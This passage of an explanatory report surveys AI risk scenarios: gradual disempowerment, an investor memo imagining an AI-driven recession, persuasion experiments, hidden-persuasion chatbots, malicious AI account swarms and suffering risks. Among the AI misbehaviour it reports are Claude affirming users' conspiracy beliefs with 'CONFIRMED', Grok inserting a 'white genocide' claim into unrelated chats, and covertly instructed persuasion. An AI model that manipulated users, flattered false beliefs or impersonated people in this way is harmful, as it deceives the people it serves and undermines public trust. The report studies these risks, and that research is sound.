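The worst case is a long, comfortable decline in which people become unhappy only after the economy has stopped needing their work. A strike would achieve nothing by then. But in a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the turning point is easier to notice because wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. Companies would still need people for the remaining tasks, so a general strike could stop production even though individual workers had little bargaining power. The opportunity might be brief if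 AI took over those tasks soon afterwards.

Governments would also have to accept slower growth. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, one country holds its AI-run firms to 4 per cent growth while an otherwise identical rival lets them grow by 8. The cautious country's economy would be about a fifth smaller than its rival's after 30 years and almost 60 per cent smaller after 60. At these rates a country could afford to act alone for decades, which casts doubt on Christiano's claim that such states would rapidly fall behind. If AI made economies double every year or two, the same policy could become ruinous within a few years, and countries would need an agreement almost immediately.

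Davidson thinks a gradual process gives people time to study the problem and use AI to help solve it, so he sees less need to work on it now. But waiting is risky if the ability to respond shrinks in the meantime. The token-tax paper recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently.

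The order of automation therefore matters. A government facing mass protests has to worry that human police and soldiers will refuse to act. If AI replaces them before it replaces office workers, that protection is gone before most people have a reason to protest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will automate because machines are faster and possibly cheaper. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past. Such an agreement would also leave citizens with some leverage after their work had lost its economic value.

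## How could AI success cause an economic collapse?

A gradual loss of human influence could take decades, and most people might grow richer for much of that time. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes a faster way for automation to go wrong, in which AI works so well that companies lay off the workers who buy one another's products. Fortune (2026) identified its authors as James van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

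### From layoffs to bad loans

At first, AI is good for investors. Companies begin replacing office workers in early 2026, profits rise, and the companies spend the savings on more AI. In October 2026, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, comes close to 8,000. Then the damage spreads:

1. **Software companies lose income.** Customers can now build their own versions of the programs they rent, so they demand discounts. ServiceNow charges for each user, so clients that cut 15 per cent of their staff also cancel 15 per cent of their licences. ServiceNow responds by laying off 15 per cent of its own workers and buying more AI.
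2. **Middlemen lose their fees.** AI shopping assistants compare every price and never renew a subscription out of habit. Travel sites, delivery apps and estate agents suffer. The assistants also pay in digital currencies to avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent.
3. **People spend less.** A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Many others do the same, which pushes down drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession.
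4. **Loans to companies go bad.** Private funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. In September 2027, Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Much of the funds' money comes from life insurers, so ordinary people's retirement savings are at risk. Markets crash in November.
5. **Investors begin to doubt mortgages.** House prices fall by 11 per cent in San Francisco and 9 per cent in Seattle. The borrowers had excellent credit records, but their lenders assumed they would keep their salaries. Missed payments are still well below 2008 levels, but the mortgage market is worth $13 trillion.

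By the date of the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 is 38 per cent below its peak.

The third step assumes a surprisingly large fall in spending. In van Geelen and Shah's story, a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without) by 3 to 4 per cent. They say that white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of this spending. If a typical 2 per cent of those workers stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 0.02 × 75 = 1.5 per cent. For a fall of 3 to 4 per cent, the workers who lost their jobs would have to have been unusually big spenders, or people still in work would have to cut back too. The story includes both effects, but van Geelen and Shah don't say how large each one is.

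### Did the memo move the market?

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day, the S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 821 points, or 1.7 per cent. Software shares fell by 3.82 per cent, according to *With his tariff plan in tatters, Trump vows* (Edwards, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

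Other news could explain much of the fall. The US Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he announced new ones of 15 per cent on the Saturday. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributed the losses to tariffs and fears about AI competition, and did not mention the memo. Some of the largest falls also had their own causes. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, fell by 9.8 per cent after the AI company Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws. *Stock Market Update*, from the financial news service Briefing.com, attributed IBM's 13 per cent fall to news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language.

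The memo's influence is easier to see in payment companies' shares. American Express fell by 7.2 per cent and Capital One by 8.8 per cent. Briefing.com linked these falls to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners. This is the memo's central argument, and both companies do badly in its story. According to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*, CNBC reported that traders were citing the memo. But Sosnick (2026), writing that day for Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the memo was already public. The memo probably contributed to the fall in payment shares, but nobody has shown how much it affected the market as a whole.

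In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. He writes that thousands of Americans panicked, partly because the Depression and the threat of war had already made them anxious. Krugman thinks investors in 2026 were similarly nervous about tariffs and a possible American attack on Iran. The comparison is limited because a listener who fled home must have believed in the invasion, while an investor could sell shares without believing the memo, just because they expected other investors to sell.

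### Ghost GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of what an economy produces. In the memo, "ghost GDP" means output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Van Geelen and Shah give the example of a computer cluster in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The cluster's output still counts towards GDP, but the machines don't spend money in shops and restaurants as the office workers did.

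Two days after the memo appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputed this in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Every sale is also a purchase, so output cannot keep rising unless consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rises too. Flight (2026) points out that the cluster's owners receive the income that workers used to earn, and they can spend it, invest it or pay tax on it.

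Households could do badly if investment replaced their spending, even though Flight is right that no output can literally vanish from circulation. The rise in investment would have to be large. Flight puts AI investment at 2 per cent of American GDP. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so a 5 per cent fall in it would equal 3.5 per cent of GDP. For AI investment alone to offset that fall, it would have to rise from 2 to 5.5 per cent of GDP, or more if companies imported the chips.

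The accounting argument also does little to rule out the recession itself. In the memo, output rises during 2026 and then falls in 2027. Spending and output can fall together without breaking any accounting rule, as they do in every recession.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a period in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Economists call this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Bank of America analysts noted in February 2026 that profits were again growing at the expense of wages in the United States. The precedent suggests that workers could miss out on the benefits of a new technology for a long time, but not that the economy would collapse, since Britain's output kept rising.

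### Does the spiral have a brake?

Van Geelen and Shah describe a "feedback loop with no natural brake" in which companies lay off workers, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop would stop.

Suppose that people who lose a dollar of wages spend 80 cents less, and that half of this money would have paid other people's wages. Each lost dollar then causes a further wage loss of 40 cents, which causes a loss of 16 cents, and so on. The total loss is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 dollars, so the spiral dies out after making the original loss about two-thirds larger.

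| Further wages lost for each dollar lost | Total loss from the first dollar |
|---|---|
| $0.40 | $1.67 |
| $0.60 | $2.50 |
| $0.80 | $5.00 |
| $0.90 | $10.00 |
| $1.00 or more | No limit |

The decline slows on its own unless each dollar lost leads to the loss of at least one more dollar. To reach that point in this example, the extra automation caused by weak sales would have to destroy another 60 cents of wages for every dollar lost. Van Geelen and Shah don't estimate this effect. Spending by people who gain from AI would weaken the feedback.

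They do explain why a recession might not stop companies from buying AI. In their example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples even though its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. But of the $30 million it saves on wages, $15 million becomes income for AI suppliers. The other $15 million can go to shareholders or customers, unless it only makes up for lost sales. The suppliers and shareholders will spend or invest some of this money.

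Losses can also keep growing when the feedback is weak, as long as AI keeps replacing more people. Suppose AI directly eliminated another $100 billion of annual wages each year for five years, and each dollar lost led to another 40 cents of losses. The total loss would eventually rise from $500 billion to about $833 billion a year. That would be very serious, but the losses would level off once AI stopped replacing people. Much of the decline in the memo comes from its technological assumption that AI improves every quarter, which would matter even without a spiral.

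Flight describes several things likely to slow that process. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use today, and the extra demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Falling wages would have the same effect. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive and the best uses come first. Voters would also probably demand government action.

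The deeper disagreement is about whether displaced workers would find new jobs. Van Geelen and Shah accept that earlier technologies created jobs. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for the next 20 years. But they argue that a general AI could also do most of the new jobs. Flight replies that many tasks involve physical work, supervision, legal responsibility or trust, and that AI is more likely to help people with these tasks than to replace them. He accepts that if companies could replace almost anyone cheaply, wages might shrink to a small share of income.

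Flight concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would require faster adoption, nearly complete replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. The story does not require conditions this extreme. Its unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent still leaves most people in work, and a large wave of layoffs with a moderate feedback could cause a severe recession.

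### Falling prices and debt

Krugman argues that AI would not reduce overall spending even if it destroyed whole industries. Higher productivity would lower prices, so people who kept their jobs could afford more. He can't think of a case in which this kind of disruption caused an economic crisis, and notes that the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

But businesses may not pass on the savings quickly. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, the gains will go largely to profits at first. They may be wrong, because a firm can't easily keep its prices up when competitors with the same technology cut theirs.

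Krugman makes an exception for the case where the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He says there is no evidence for this. But the memo describes this kind of loss in its discussion of software loans and mortgages, which Krugman doesn't address because he treats the memo as mainly about middlemen. Data on how much the most exposed workers and companies owe would test the scenario better than general arguments about productivity.

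### Employment evidence from 2026

Flight's evidence from early 2026 showed little sign of the crisis. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent, job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. The last two figures are weak evidence. AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, and a survey of people who use AI would miss AI systems that work without human users.

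Payroll records are more informative. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because employers hired less, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

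Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, which grew faster than American firms in general, so the 6 per cent is not a national figure.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Hiring may therefore have fallen partly because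 fewer people left jobs that needed filling. The comparison between firms can't rule out wider job losses, though, since firms that use AI might take business from those that don't.

The memo's fictional crisis begins when well-paid professionals with mortgages lose their jobs, whereas the changes in these studies mostly affect people in their twenties who have trouble getting hired. These younger workers earn and borrow less, so their difficulties would do less damage to spending and banks. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) does report some layoffs attributable to AI, mainly in finance and information technology. But DG Trésor also warns that researchers can't yet determine the total effect on employment, because companies have used AI too little and for too short a time.

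Stable employment up to mid-2026 therefore counts against the early part of the memo's timeline, but doesn't rule out such a crisis later. The clearest early sign would be falling employment among experienced professionals. Spending might fall later, since van Geelen and Shah expect high earners to live on savings for two or three quarters before cutting back.

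## How could many small manipulations add up to a catastrophe?

In scenarios of diffuse manipulation, millions of small acts of influence cause a society to lose its ability to govern itself, and nobody controls the overall result.

Small manipulations could add up in three ways. Companies can tune their systems to hold people's attention or sell them things. Governments and political groups can use AI to persuade people. People can also hand their judgement to an assistant they trust, even if nobody is trying to persuade them. These need different remedies, since a ban on political deepfakes, for example, would not stop an assistant from agreeing with everything its user believes.

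### Influence without a plan to rule

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) explains why companies want to influence behaviour. Internet companies first recorded people's searches and clicks to improve their services. They then used these records to predict what people would do, and sold advertising based on the predictions. Zuboff argues that companies eventually found it more reliable to steer people towards the predicted behaviour. In the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, for example, players walk around real towns to catch imaginary creatures, and businesses paid to become places in the game so that players would visit them.

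Unlike the totalitarian governments Caplan studied, a company with this kind of power doesn't need to convert anyone to an ideology. The result would look more like the contented society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* than like a police state. Zuboff wrote before chatbots became popular, but a company that earns money from the time people spend with an assistant has the same motive.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could reshape culture without any plan to rule. Large societies depend on shared stories, such as religions, laws and money. Unlike a printing press, AI can write new stories and choose which ones to spread. Harari's main example is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The company had set the algorithms to increase engagement, and outrage increased it. Harari compares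 the algorithms to newspaper editors who decide what goes on the front page.

Facebook's role in Myanmar shows that a system can contribute to terrible harm without anyone at the company intending it. But people wrote the posts, and the army drove the Rohingya from their homes. The algorithms made an existing conflict worse, which doesn't show that they could create a new culture.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

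Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which small harms like these weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares the build-up of harms to climate change, where each emission makes almost no difference but the total can be disastrous.

Her example takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved:

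- **Manipulation.** Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible. Each successful manipulation leaves people more vulnerable to the next.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Fake messages imitate friends and relatives so well that people can't trust private conversations either.
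- **Surveillance and the erosion of trust.** Democracies adopt methods once associated with dictatorships. Citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
- **Economic destabilisation.** AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
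- **Rights infringement.** AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. People who know they are being watched stop criticising those in power.

Then the collapse begins:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity.
2. Financial markets, which automated trading has already made unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow.
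3. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail because conditions have changed so much.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh mostly describes the harms separately, and their effects on one another become clear only after the cyberattack. Manipulation matters in her story because it makes recovery from the blackout harder, not because it causes the blackout. The most relevant evidence would therefore show whether AI makes people less able to cooperate in an emergency, rather than whether it can change their political opinions.

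Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Jedlička's complaint that nothing in the scenario slows the harms is also fair, since Kasirzadeh's story has none of the partial recoveries that appear in her diagram of the process.

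She also accepts that it is hard to predict how small disruptions will interact, and that researchers don't yet know which signs would show that a collapse was near. She recommends a network of monitoring bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### How persuasive is AI in experiments?

The best evidence about deliberate persuasion comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical political advertisement. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

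The model had more influence on people who opposed its candidate. When it discussed policy, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. Smithsonian Magazine reported an average shift of about ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

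Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran larger experiments in Britain, with 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted their ratings by almost 12 points. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

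Information about the individual user added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the idea, which Kasirzadeh uses, that AI would be dangerous mainly because it could tailor propaganda to each person.

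Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using its predictions to choose replies made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so persuasive AI need not be limited to a few companies. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

By 2026, AI could beat expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and came almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received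 extra coaching.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. But people were poor at noticing when that information was false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to.

Persuasion can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign that used AI to mobilise its supporters might therefore have a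 large effect that would not show up in opinion polls.

### How many votes could move?

Small effects can matter when AI reaches many people. Suppose a campaign uses AI to reach 10 million of 100 million voters and changes the votes of 3 per cent of those it reaches. That is 300,000 votes, or 0.3 per cent of the total. If all these people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 600,000 votes, because one loses 300,000 and the other gains them.

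The result depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change to the example | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| No change | 300,000 |
| Only a third of the effect remains on election day | 100,000 |
| The campaign reaches one voter in a hundred | 30,000 |
| An equally persuasive rival campaign reaches half as many people | 150,000 |

A 3-point shift in the experiments also doesn't mean that 3 per cent of votes would change. Someone whose support for a candidate falls from 95 to 92 will almost certainly vote the same way, but the same drop near the middle of the scale might change a person's vote.

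Reaching people may be the hardest part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that few people discuss elections with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote. Campaigns could instead use AI to contact voters by text message, but voters can ignore a message more easily than a paid participant can leave an experiment.

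### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

A company could also change a popular chatbot's instructions so that it quietly promoted a political view. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations about subjects such as baseball. That attempt was too obvious to fool many people. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most useful one on diffuse manipulation so far because it tested a subtler version.

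The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This version was instructed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

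Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted about 1 per cent of participants, while the open conversation shifted about 21 per cent.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income and did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for all participants, but four in ten people in the group still never saw one.

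People who encountered the argument were not much more persuaded, perhaps because a short remark is weaker than a long discussion. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew with time. These results are direct evidence against the idea that small nudges automatically add up.

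The experiment covered only one issue for eight weeks and used only written instructions. Training a model specifically for persuasion can make it more effective, and a company could slant answers on hundreds of topics for years. But Velez and colleagues point out that slanting that many answers would give outside auditors many more chances to detect the bias, since hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers.

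### Malicious swarms and false consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about large groups of AI-controlled accounts rather than a single chatbot. Each account would have a lasting identity and remember earlier conversations. The accounts would work towards a common goal with little human supervision, but write in different styles, so they would be harder to detect than older bots that repeated the same message.

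The article, published in *Science* in 2026, is an argument about what could happen and does not measure any swarm's effects. Its clearest example of an earlier influence campaign is a limited one, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 US election. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of such human-run campaigns by testing many messages and adapting them quickly.

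A swarm might not need strong arguments. Thousands of accounts that seem independent could make it seem that most people already hold a view, and people often adjust their opinions to match those around them. The swarm could also damage a group's collective judgement. When many people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is often better than an expert's guess. A shared influence pushes the errors in the same direction, so averaging removes less of the error.

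Even a weak correlation between people's errors can make a group's judgment much less reliable. If 100 people estimate something and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 independent people. This can happen without any individual becoming much worse at judging. Newspapers and television can also correlate people's errors, so the danger depends on how much AI adds to existing influences.

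Schroeder and colleagues describe several other ways swarms could cause harm. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. They could also fill the web with false claims that later enter the training data of AI models. The pro-Russian Pravda network already seems to do something like this, publishing the same articles on hundreds of websites that few humans visit. In the most extreme case, swarms could undermine trust in courts and election officials until people accept a government's decision to postpone an election.

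Schroeder and colleagues say these outcomes depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond. Social media companies have some reason to act, because they lose money if users leave, but fake accounts can also increase the activity that attracts advertisers. The researchers therefore want independent audits and tools that warn users about suspicious accounts.

### When people hand over their judgement

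People can also lose control of their beliefs and decisions when they ask AI for help. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for ones that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. An AI model rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private messages.

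The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to agree with people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In other conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages with little or no change. A few later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

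These are mostly measures of risk. The researchers found evidence of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They consider both figures minimums, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. Relying on advice is also not always harmful, since patients rightly rely on their doctors.

The numbers are for conversations rather than people, so the total harm is hard to judge. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. If these were spread evenly among users, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one of these in a year. But they are probably spread unevenly, and a small number of vulnerable people may have many of them while most people have none. That would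 be a serious welfare problem, but less likely to weaken a whole society.

The reasons to expect the problem to grow are more worrying than its present size. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Developers often use such ratings to train their models, so they could accidentally reward an assistant for encouraging false beliefs. The commercial motive Zuboff describes would make this worse if approval also kept customers paying. The share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. For example, the mix of people who chose to rate their conversations may have changed.

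### Do small effects last and accumulate?

A single conversation has little effect after several months. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later study with expert persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on charitable donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

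Repeated conversations might sustain an effect. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and a third of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total levels off near 10 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 15 points. If four-fifths survived each month, it would level off near 50. Whether small manipulations add up therefore depends heavily on how quickly they fade and whether a tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. Researchers have not yet tested this over years.

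Rival messages could cancel out some of the effects. Both main candidates in an election can use AI, and Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside experiments hear many competing arguments. But one side may have better systems or reach more people. The companies that supply the AI could also decide which positions it will argue for. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-intentioned swarms could balance malicious ones, because outrage spreads easily online and honest groups would refuse to impersonate people.

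Even equally matched campaigns would cancel out only each other's effects on which side people support. If both fill the internet with false claims and fake supporters, they could leave the election result unchanged but make everyone less sure of what to believe. That loss of trust would matter more to Kasirzadeh's scenario than the election result.

People may become warier as they learn what AI can do. Participants in the hidden-persuasion experiment were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it, even though its remarks were brief. However, they did not use it less during the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues report no evidence that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, so a label alone may offer little protection.

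Wariness makes people harder to deceive, but someone who distrusts everything online is also harder to warn about a real danger. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers might even want the public to discover their fake accounts, because people would then begin to suspect real ones. Wariness would help most if people moved their trust to reliable sources, such as news organisations that correct their mistakes. If they stopped trusting anyone, a government trying to restore order after a blackout would face the problem that Kasirzadeh describes, even if nobody had believed the propaganda.

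## Which futures are considered worse than extinction?

Most scenario writers treat human extinction as the worst outcome. A smaller group argues that humanity, or whatever replaces it, could survive in such misery that an empty world would have been better. People already make similar judgements about their own lives. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions, but some people do choose to die in countries that allow euthanasia.

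Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a possible future in which severe suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) defines the term almost identically. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* notes that researchers in this field often have in mind something even worse than a permanent human tyranny, such as a dictatorship that settles space.

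### When does suffering outweigh survival?

An s-risk is not necessarily worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The suffering would be astronomical, but happy beings would still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, and many people would prefer that future to an empty universe.

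Sotala and Gloor use a simple score to show when a future is worse than extinction. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. They distinguish three outcomes that classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would judge differently.

| Outcome | What happens | Classical utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | Part of a huge population suffers terribly, enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history | Bad, but acceptable as the price of much more happiness |
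| Net suffering | At some point, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones | Bad, but acceptable if enough happy lives follow |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of time | Never acceptable |

The score is crude because it gives a life of mild sadness the same −1 as a lifetime of torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead uses an "exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to offset a given amount of suffering. Suppose someone expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. At an exchange rate of one to one, the balance is 100 − 1 = +99. If each unit of suffering takes 1,000 units of happiness to offset, the balance is 100 − 1,000 = −900. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether preventing extinction does good.

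Some philosophers require a lot of happiness to outweigh suffering because they think people should make existing beings happy but have no duty to create new happy ones. On this view, someone who never exists misses nothing, while someone who exists in agony is badly off. Others believe no amount of happiness can make up for torture. In the Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, happiness is largely the absence of suffering, so creating extra pleasure achieves little unless it relieves someone's suffering.

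All these views are disputed. The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it remarkably hard to construct an acceptable theory in which creating new people is neutral. A theory in which nothing can offset torture implies that an empty universe is better than one with trillions of wonderful lives and one torture victim. Knutsson and Vinding point out that some suffering-focused views avoid this extreme by also giving happiness a moral role.

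Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, makes a case against space settlement that doesn't depend on adding up happiness and suffering. He argues that a driver may speed slightly to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at more risk, but may not do so just to give someone more intense pleasure. Settling space to create happy lives resembles speeding for pleasure. The people in a terrible future would also be different people from those who would have lived in a good one, so the victims would bear a risk taken for others' benefit. The argument is weaker against preventing extinction, which also saves people who are alive now.

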